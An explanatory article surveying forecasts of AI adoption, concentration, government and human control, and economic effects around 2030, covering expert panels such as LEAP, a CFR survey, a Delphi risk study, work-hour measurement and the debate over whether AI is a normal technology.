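# Forecasts of AI access, adoption, control and safety around 2030

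## What do these forecasts cover, and how are they made?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) around 2030 are estimates of how widely people will use it, who will be able to build it, who will control it and how much harm it will do. Computer scientists, economists, foreign-policy specialists and professional forecasters make them, and governments and companies use them to plan. Surveys of AI researchers in the 2010s dealt mostly with technical milestones, such as when machines would outperform people at every task. Since 2025, research groups have asked more about society, and their panels include economists and policy specialists as well as engineers.

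### Four subjects that can move apart

Distribution means the spread of two abilities, to build AI and to use it, across companies, countries and people. Much of the argument about building concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *AI and the Next Global Order*, a 2026 questionnaire from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, describes the frontier as "a moving target, not today's benchmark". A country could therefore have a model in 2035 that beats anything from 2026 and still be well behind the frontier. Concentration means that only a few actors can build frontier AI, and dispersion means that many can. Use may spread while building stays concentrated. For example, one rich company can train an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may then download, run and modify. Users of a closed model depend on the developer's service.

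Adoption is how many people and organisations use AI, how much of their activity they use it for, and how much autonomy they give it. Adoption can be widespread even when control is concentrated. For example, a billion people could talk to chatbots every week while two firms owned all the models behind them. Access also doesn't guarantee adoption, since a hospital may have an excellent diagnostic system available but not use it because nobody has settled who is liable for its mistakes.

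Control has two senses. Government control is the power of states to restrict, direct or own AI development and release. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, an episode noted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The order changed who could use the models but not how many companies could build them. Human control is the ability of people to direct, correct and stop AI systems. Government control does not ensure human control, since a state that owned a laboratory might still fail to correct a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

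Safety covers both the harm AI does and how safe people judge it to be. Even a system under perfect human control is dangerous if its owner wants help with a cyberattack.

### Panels, opinion surveys and scenarios

In a probability panel, researchers ask forecasters for numbers about outcomes that can be checked later, such as the percentage of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2030. They specify in advance which data will settle each question, so they can score every answer when the date arrives and reward honesty. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event probability *p* receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it does not. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3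 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.30 if they say 100%.

Panels of this kind have trouble forecasting anything that no statistic measures. Nobody can score their forecasts for 2030 until that year, either. Organisers partly address this delay by including questions with earlier dates, in the hope that accuracy over one or two years is some indication of judgement over ten.

Opinion surveys suit broader questions, such as whether the world's rules on AI will be consistent with one another. They show the spread of opinion in a particular group at a particular time. Respondents usually place themselves on a scale, and a score of 30 out of 100 is not a 30% probability. Two people who both choose 30 may have quite different futures in mind, and nobody can prove their answers right or wrong afterwards.

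Scenario writers describe coherent possible futures, usually without giving probabilities, as in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Scenarios are especially useful for exploring how rapid progress, job losses and neglect of safety might occur together and reinforce one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares this approach to defence planning, where officials prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. But readers cannot learn from a scenario what to expect. Each added detail makes the story more vivid and less likely to come true as written.

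Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to their predicting different things. One may be predicting what AI will be able to do, another what organisations will be using, and a third how much society will have changed. Much disagreement remains even when forecasters agree on definitions. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

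### How to read the numbers

In an invented example, seven forecasters estimate what percentage of a country's schools will use an AI tutor at the end of 2030. They answer 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 45 and 80. The median forecast is the middle one, 20%. The average is higher, about 29%, because the answer of 80 pulls it up. If that person had answered 100, the average would have risen further but the median would not have changed. The lower quartile is 10% and the upper quartile is 45%, so roughly the middle half of the group lies between those two figures. That range measures how much the forecasters disagree with one another.

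Each forecaster is also unsure of their own answer. The person who answered 30% might add a 25th percentile of 15% and a 75th percentile of 55%, meaning they see a one-in-four chance that the result will be below 15% and the same chance that it will be above 55%. The same group median can therefore come from confident forecasters who disagree widely or from unsure forecasters who largely agree.

A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens first. Say the same person gives a 60% chance that at least half of the schools will use the tutor if AI progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it is not. If she puts the chance of rapid progress at 25%, her overall forecast is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. Quoting the 60% without its condition would make her forecast look twice as high as it is.

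The gap between 60% and 20% does not necessarily measure the effect of rapid progress. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a third factor may drive both the condition and the outcome. For instance, a booming economy could pay for both faster AI research and new school software. The Forecasting Research Institute accordingly describes its own conditional questions as a way to "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress.

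### The three main sources

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest source of checkable forecasts about AI and society. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel about once a month for at least three years, in numbered waves of five or six questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the founding sample of 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

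Besides the experts, 60 superforecasters answered the questions. Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and most of these had finished in the top 2% of a contest on world politics sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. About 1,400 members of the American public also answered, many of them keen participants in the institute's earlier studies.

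Before they answer, panellists see background information and, where figures exist, a historical baseline. They give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates for most quantities and explain their reasoning in writing. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

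People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it, so Murphy and colleagues compared respondents with all the people they had invited. Ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, were more common among respondents (28%) than invitees (14%). Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. The researchers then gave more weight to answers from under-represented groups, and their main conclusions did not change.

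LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also show whether their opinions change. With a new sample each time, it would be hard to tell whether people had changed their minds or different people had answered. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded to the same question in both summer 2025 and spring 2026.

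CFR's opinion survey has a longer horizon. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that 362 people responded between 30 April and 16 June 2026, and 237 of them answered every section. CFR recruited by email among its own members and a network of foreign-policy institutes around the world. Of the respondents who gave personal details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. About 73% rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, and 39% said the same of the technical side of AI.

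Respondents to the CFR questionnaire answered two central questions, both about 2035 rather than 2030, by moving a slider from 0 to 100. For frontier AI, 0 meant that two or three actors could build it and 100 meant that dozens could, with no label for numbers in between, such as five or ten. For international governance, 0 meant common rules with enforcement in all major countries, and 100 meant a separate, competing framework in each. Brandt and Segal reverse the governance scale in their results and report it as a coherence score, so a low number means fragmentation. The questionnaire also listed events, including a serious AI accident and the nationalisation of a leading laboratory, and respondents said how far each would shift their two estimates.

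The fullest source on the risks of AI is a Delphi study. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually over several rounds. Anonymity reduces the influence of well-known experts and of the majority, and repetition resolves disagreements that came only from misreading a definition. Experts who agree at the end can still be wrong.

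Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to late 2030, under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as now and add no new AI-specific safeguards. In the other scenario, they adopt pragmatic safeguards. For each risk, the experts divided their probability across a five-step scale of harm. The top step, "catastrophic", begins at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. Saeri and colleagues present the resulting percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

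The Delphi study's thresholds for catastrophe are much lower than LEAP's. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed no one would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study but not in LEAP.

### LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid progress

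Many LEAP forecasts depend on how capable AI becomes by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for AI progress by then. AI is a useful assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and as good as or better than the best human workers in the rapid one.

| Area | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all those of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
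| Research | Good literature reviews, rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Automated laboratories with human assistants make fast, incremental advances | Years of work shrink to days, weeks or months, with major breakthroughs |
| Customer service | AI resolves most complaints alongside staff | AI can replace nearly all staff | No human agent can outperform AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels fit to publish after normal editing | Novels fit to win a major prize |
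| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Coffee and dishwashing in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | The same in any US home, at human speed | Chores and plumbing repairs in any home in the world, faster than most people |

The descriptions concern what AI can do, not how much people use it. An ability counts only if the computing costs no more than a suitable human professional's pay for the same working time, and the results are about as dependable as the professional's. Progress may be uneven. A world with excellent software agents but clumsy robots, for example, fits none of the three columns well, so panellists have to pick the closest match.

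In the original question, panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description in December 2030, so their answers are expected shares of a vote, not probabilities that a scenario will come true. Later waves use the descriptions as conditions. In the wave on risks and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the summer of 2026, panellists forecast deaths, crime or economic growth assuming that progress by 2030 has been slow or rapid.

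### AI in late 2026

The first LEAP panellists answered in mid-2025, and AI has changed considerably since then. The UK government says that AI systems in 2026 already work with high autonomy and surpass experts in certain domains. The research group METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, when LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at just over three hours, and stronger models have come out since. AI companies also have political weight. Brandt and Segal note that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the French firm Mistral joined the leaders of the Group of Seven at their June summit. AI has also become good at forecasting. *FutureEval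 Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The humans did better, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The experts who spoke to Alexander thought that AI still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

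## How much will people and firms use AI by 2030?

The median expert on the LEAP panel expects generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. The median expert also expects 15% of American adults to use AI daily for companionship, and AI to use 7% of the country's electricity. Murphy and colleagues collected these forecasts in the second half of 2025.

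| US measure | Starting figure panellists saw | Median expert, 2027 | Median expert, 2030 | Middle half of experts, 2030 | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2% (2024) | 8% | 18% | 9–30% | Superforecasters close to experts; public 10% |
| Adults using AI for companionship daily | 6% (2025) | 10% | 15% | 11–25% | Superforecasters close to experts; public lower for 2040 |
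| Electricity used by AI | 1% (2024) | 4% | 7% | 5–10% | Superforecasters 6%; public close to experts |

Experts disagree most about work. A quarter of them answered 9% or less, a quarter answered 30% or more, and the top tenth went above 40%. Individual experts were also unsure, with a typical expert seeing a one-in-four chance that the figure would be 9% or lower and the same chance that it would exceed 28%. When Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each expert's answers and pooled the curves, disagreement between experts accounted for 47% of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 53%. Economists, computer scientists, policy specialists and people in the industry gave similar forecasts.

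The companionship forecast starts from a July 2025 poll by AP-NORC, an American survey centre, in which 6% of adults said they used AI for companionship at least once a day and 16% said they had ever done so. Among people under 30, 25% had tried it. The median expert expects daily use to reach 30% of adults by 2040, and the median member of the public expects 20%.

Part of the rise could come from differences in how polls word the question. AP-NORC left "companionship" undefined, while the organisers will settle the forecast using polls that ask about companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day at work might answer no to a question about companionship alone but yes to one that includes emotional support.

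Electricity consumption is a less reliable measure of how much people use AI. The US has no official figure for AI's share of electricity use, so the Forecasting Research Institute estimated it at 1.0% for 2024. The question counts all the power that specialised AI servers draw, including for training new models, which by one estimate takes 40% of AI's energy. Consumption could therefore rise because developers train larger models, even if public use doesn't grow, and more efficient chips could hide growth in use. According to LEAP's report on its second wave (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

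The median of 7% is about one and a half times what all US data centres used when the panel answered. Panellists had seen a National Academies report that put all data centres, including those that do no AI work, at 4.6 to 9.1% of US electricity demand in 2030, and an estimate of around 10% for AI alone from the research group Epoch AI. The median is within the National Academies range and below Epoch AI's estimate.

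### What counts as an AI-assisted hour

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to settle the work question with a survey that Bick, Blandin and Deming introduced in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, a regional branch of the US central bank, publishes the results. The three economists recruit Americans aged 18 to 64 from a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample. They weight the answers so the sample matches the government's labour-force survey in age, education, occupation and other traits. The first full survey, in August 2024, received 5,014 responses.

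Bick, Blandin and Deming explain the calculation in the notes to their data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. Workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week report whether they used it on one workday, more than one or every workday. They also report how long they actively used it on those days: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Because each answer covers a range, the economists calculate the lowest and highest number of hours consistent with it, and the published figure is the midpoint. Workers who did not use generative AI that week count as zero.

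Suppose an accountant works five eight-hour days a week and uses AI on two to four of them, for between 15 minutes and an hour each day. She spends at least half an hour a week using it, or 1.25% of her working time, and at most four hours, or 10%. The midpoint is about 5.6%, but her true figure could be less than a quarter of that or nearly double.

A larger weakness of the method as a guide to 2030 is that survey respondents report how long they actively use AI, not how much work it does. One LEAP panellist asked what would happen if someone used AI to write a brief in 30 minutes instead of five hours. The survey would count only the 30 minutes. An AI agent that worked unattended all afternoon would add only the few minutes its user spent instructing and checking it. If a firm fully automated a job, the job's hours would drop out of the total without adding any AI-assisted hours. The measured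 share could therefore level off while AI did more of the work with less supervision.

### Why the starting point is both 2% and 4.1%

Reports sometimes describe the 18% forecast as a ninefold increase and sometimes as a fourfold one because of revisions to the survey. In the first version of their paper, Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5% of US work hours in August 2024. LEAP panellists saw the midpoint of that range, 2%.

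Bick and colleagues ran the survey again in November 2024 with a new question about time, and the estimated share of work hours assisted by AI rose to between 1.3 and 5.4%. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reports that 21.8% of workers had used AI in the previous week, and that it had assisted between 6.0 and 24.9% of those users' hours. Multiplying 21.8% by each of those figures gives the range for all workers' hours.

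Bick and colleagues later changed the order of the survey's questions and revised their results for 2024. The February 2025 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reported that 23% of workers had used AI for their job in the previous week, and a later version raised this to 27%. The estimated share of work hours assisted by AI became 1.6 to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Use was fairly stable between August and November 2024, so most of the apparent doubling from 2% to 4.1% reflects better measurement rather than more use.

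Panellists thus started from a figure about half the revised one. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 4%, which the revised series had already reached a year earlier. Nobody knows what they would have answered if they had seen 4.1%, but an expert who expected use to multiply by nine would have said 37% for 2030, and one who expected it to rise by 16 percentage points would have said 20%. The published median of 18% is therefore probably somewhat lower than it would have been with the right baseline.

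### How 39% of workers become 6% of hours

The newest figures come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the St. Louis Fed's database. By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Over the same period, the AI-assisted share of work hours grew from 4.1% to 6.3%.

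A small invented workforce shows how both figures can be true. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, making 4,000 hours in all, and 40 of them use AI:

- 10 heavy users spend three hours a day on it, or 150 hours a week between them.
- 20 regular users spend four hours a week each, or 80 hours.
- 10 light users spend two hours a week each, or 20 hours.

Together they use AI for 250 hours, which is 6.25% of the total. The 10 heavy users account for more than half of it.

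If 39.2% of workers use AI each week and AI assists 6.3% of all work hours, the average user relies on AI for about 16% of the working week. If every US worker became a weekly user and used AI that much, AI would assist about 16% of hours, still short of the experts' median forecast of 18%. To reach 18%, existing users would also have to rely on AI for more of their working time.

AI use has spread across most kinds of work, but heavy use is still unusual. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations at least half of workers use it. A November 2024 survey found that people in computing and mathematical jobs used AI for nearly 12% of their working hours, compared with 1.3% for people in personal services.

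However, AI use has changed quickly in some occupations. Bick and colleagues estimate that the share of AI-assisted work hours in the life, physical and social sciences rose from 3.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 10.1% in the second. A single quarter's figure for one occupation is therefore too noisy to rely on.

### Which forecasts are on course

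The work measure had reached 6.3% by mid-2026, about a third of the median forecast for 2030. It was much closer to the 8% that experts expected for the end of 2027.

The share rose by 2.2 percentage points in the six quarters to the second quarter of 2026. If it rises by another 2.2 points in each of the three six-quarter periods left before the end of 2030, it will be about 8.5% at the end of 2027 and 13% at the end of 2030. If it instead grows by 54% each period, as it did in the last one, it will reach nearly 10% and then 23%. The experts' forecast of 18% is about midway between these two results for 2030. The public's median forecast of 10% would require growth in percentage points to slow to just over half its recent pace. Two data points are weak grounds for extrapolation, but the recent data fit the experts' forecast better than the public's.

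The panel now also expects AI to have larger effects in general. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. Compared with nine months earlier, both experts and superforecasters gave higher odds to the upper levels of the scale, such as an impact comparable to that of agriculture. Experts still considered a "technology of the century", such as electricity, the most likely level, giving it 35% on average. These changes suggest that the 2025 adoption forecasts may be lower than the panel would give today, although a greater expected impact in 2040 does not translate directly into more hours of use in 2030.

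The number of users has grown faster than hours of use. ChatGPT had just over 300 million weekly users in December 2024, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. These totals can't be added, because many people use both products and OpenAI counts weekly users while Google counts monthly users. The totals also count someone who asks for one recipe a week the same as a programmer who works with AI all day.

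Survey results vary just as much with the period the question covers. Gallup found that 45% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2025, but only about 10% used it daily. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) counted use at home as well as at work and found that 54.6% of adults under 65 used generative AI. These figures are all for the US, and *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) shows that adoption differs widely between the US and Europe.

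### What firms report and expect

The US Census Bureau's business survey found that 3.7% of firms used generative AI in December 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024. Two years later, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the share of firms using any kind of AI at 69%. They surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, working with central banks to get a high response rate.

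Growth explains part of the gap between 5.4% and 69%, but the two surveys also cover different countries and define use differently. Yotzov and colleagues, for example, include machine learning for data processing as well as text and image generation. They note that published estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. Employers may also not know whether their staff use AI. Bick and colleagues concluded in 2024 that many people used generative AI at firms that had not officially adopted it.

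*Firm Data on AI* reports that about 75% of executives expect their firms to use AI within the next three years, only six percentage points more than the share whose firms use it now. How much firms will use it is less certain. More than two-thirds of the executives use AI themselves in a typical week, but average use is only 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

More than 90% of them said that AI had not changed the number of people they employed over the previous three years, and 89% said that it had not changed sales per employee. American workers, however, say that AI is already saving them time. In the St. Louis Fed survey, users estimate how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. Their answers imply that it saved 1.6% of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in early 2026.

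Workers may overestimate how much time they save, since they have to imagine a week without AI. The savings could also be real but invisible to executives. The St. Louis Fed's economists suggest that some workers finish early without telling their employer and use the extra time for leisure, which makes them better off without raising the firm's output.

Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity (output per person) by 1.4% on average, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. That cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. American executives expect a larger productivity gain, of 2.25%.

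These gains are modest for a technology that some developers expect to transform the economy, but they would arrive sooner than some economic models project. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that AI will raise US productivity by 1.5% by 2035. Executives expect almost as much by about 2028. They know their own firms well, but most have not yet observed the effect they are predicting.

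Employees and executives expect AI to affect jobs differently. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to workers in the US, who predicted that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years. The executives came from four countries, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap. LEAP's experts forecast the total number of white-collar jobs in the US, and their median was growth of 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. That forecast covers every influence on employment, including the state of the economy, so the shortfall of nearly five percentage points is not an estimate of the jobs AI will take.

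## Will adoption keep pace with what AI can do?

A new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day its developer releases it. Hospitals, law firms and factories may then take years to work out how to use it. Some forecasters expect this delay to persist however good AI becomes, so that AI spreads over decades, as electricity did. Others think the delay will almost disappear once AI can do a whole job.

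### The case for a long lag

The best-known case for slow adoption is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. Their "normal" technologies include transformative ones such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades, and they call this the median outcome rather than a certainty.

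Narayanan and Kapoor divide how a technology develops and spreads into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt to them. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives a software example of each stage: large language models, an AI code editor, individuals making simple apps with AI, and "extreme personalization". Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in the first does not speed up the last. In an interview with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan said that the pace of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour and how fast organisations can find new business models.

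In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, the two argue that better AI would not remove these limits, because many of them lie outside the AI system. Earlier software has already sped up much of the work that AI does well, and the remaining bottleneck is often regulation or another outside constraint. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Competition can also cancel out the gains in law and scientific research. For example, neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both use AI to file twice as many motions.

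Caution slows high-stakes uses further. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Doctors who let a chatbot make their decisions would risk malpractice suits and breach professional codes, and regulators control which medical devices they may use. The usage figures predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they are better evidence of how caution slows adoption than of how doctors use AI now.

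The guide also warns against mistaking access for use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about ChatGPT's early growth is weaker, because the slowdown they described did not last. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months but had only 200 million a year later. They took this as a sign that the supply of curious early users had run out, but growth then picked up again, to more than a billion weekly users.

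In 2025 they thought AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) now takes the possibility seriously and says that the framework holds unless this happens. He still doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research group that will measure progress towards self-improvement, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, so their forecast of slow change does not depend on AI stalling.

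### The case for fast adoption

People who expect fast adoption compare AI to a new employee, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to a new machine. A manufacturer may have to rearrange a production line around a new machine, but an employer who hires a remote worker provides an account, some documents and a few introductions. An AI system that could do everything a remote worker does would use the same email and files and ask the same colleagues for help, so the employer would have little to reorganise and could run a thousand copies of it the next day.

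Competition would then keep the most cautious firms from setting the pace of adoption. If one accounting firm halved its costs this way, its rivals would have to follow or lose clients, and a start-up with no old routines could enter the market with hardly any staff.

This argument depends on AI doing the whole job. If AI can do only 80% of an accountant's work, the firm still needs accountants for the rest, and somebody has to redesign how work passes between them and the software. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, that redesign is the slow part. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) says the only fundamental disagreement left is over the range of AI's abilities. According to theahura, nobody has explained why AI could not learn any particular human task, including managing other AIs. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing a task, then train the next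 model on the recordings. If AI can do everything better than people can, theahura writes, it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left for people.

That conclusion is too quick, because an AI that is able to do a job may not be allowed to do it. An AI that reasoned better than any judge could not hear a case until a legislature allowed it to. Competition is also weak in courts, state schools and many hospitals, because their users cannot easily go elsewhere. The remote-worker argument is therefore most persuasive for private firms that sell digital work and face few rules.

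Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects to concluding from this that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. The criticism is fair, because the early years could look much the same whether the full change took five years or forty.

Some leaders of AI companies expect AI to bring major changes soon. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that an unprecedented class of technology could arrive within two years and bring "immense change". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Both have seen models that outsiders have not, but they also work for a company that gains when people think AI is powerful.

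### What economists expect at each speed of progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same people how fast AI will progress and how the US economy would perform at different rates of progress. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they invited completed it. Two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous economists. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match the people they had invited, but this changed the results little.

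On average, economists gave LEAP's slow-progress scenario a 39% chance, its moderate scenario 47% and its rapid scenario 14%. They therefore gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance, close to the figures from the AI experts (62%), the public (59%) and the superforecasters (55%).

| Economists' median forecast for the US | Starting figure | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Overall forecast |
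|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in GDP, 2025–2029 | 2.4% (2021–2025) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Labour-force participation, start of 2030 | 62.6% (January 2025) | 61.5% | Between slow and rapid | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Yearly growth in labour productivity, 2030 | 1.9% (2025) | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 3.35% (2024) | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |

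GDP is the economy's total output, and labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. For participation in the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues give 59.3% in their text and 59.1% in a chart.

Most economists expect large advances in AI and an economy that grows about as fast as it does now. These beliefs are consistent, since weighting each growth forecast by the chance of its scenario gives 0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3%, or about 2.5%, which matches the overall forecast, though medians do not have to combine this neatly. Economists think that AI able to finish five-day software jobs would add only about 0.6 percentage points a year compared with slow progress. They expect more growth from rapid progress but consider it too unlikely to raise the overall forecast much. Still, eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger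 and colleagues collected are lower, at 1.9 to 2.1%.

Labour force participation would fall even with slow AI progress, mainly because the population is ageing. The gap between the slow and rapid forecasts for 2030 is 2.2 percentage points, or about 6 million of the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. By 2050 the gap is 4.2 points, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. They caution that, as with other conditional forecasts, the gap does not isolate AI's effect.

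Timing lowers the growth forecasts for 2030, because they cover 2025 to 2029 while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. The most capable systems would therefore arrive after the forecast period. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year in 2045–2049 even if progress by 2030 is rapid. AI experts expect 5.3%. No group's median is close to the 30% a year that some theorists of explosive growth discuss. The economists are also very unsure about the rapid scenario, with a typical range of 1 to 7% for growth in the late 2040s.

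### Why rapid progress moves the economists so little

In their written reasons, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some added that gains would be small wherever human labour remained the bottleneck. Others noted that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build.

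Many of their other reasons had nothing to do with adoption. An ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change could all hold growth down even if every firm adopted AI immediately, so a forecast of 2.5% growth only partly reflects an expectation of slow adoption.

The economists' forecast for work hours is more direct, and it already looks low. Their 10.1% for 2030 is almost the same as the LEAP public's forecast, which the true figure will exceed if use keeps growing at its recent pace. Even if the economists underestimated how quickly people would start using AI, they could still be right that productivity will take much longer to respond.

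The study also offers some evidence on theahura's claim that the dispute is about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 16% of the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, while disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. So economists who assume the same AI capabilities still disagree about how they would affect growth.

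Each scenario combines software and robots, so two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine different AI. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because most people who departed from the descriptions imagined faster software and slower robots. They also suspect that respondents may have stayed too close to past trends, since the survey prominently displayed historical data next to each question.

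In February 2026, LEAP's panellists gave rapid AI progress a higher chance than respondents to the economists' study had earlier, but the two groups' economic forecasts were almost the same.

### Coding agents as an early test

A short lag between AI capability and adoption should appear first in software engineering. AI is more capable there than in most professions, engineers have adopted it exceptionally fast, and few regulations limit its use. Coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, have become everyday tools within a few years, so the stage of adoption when individuals start using a product clearly doesn't have to take decades.

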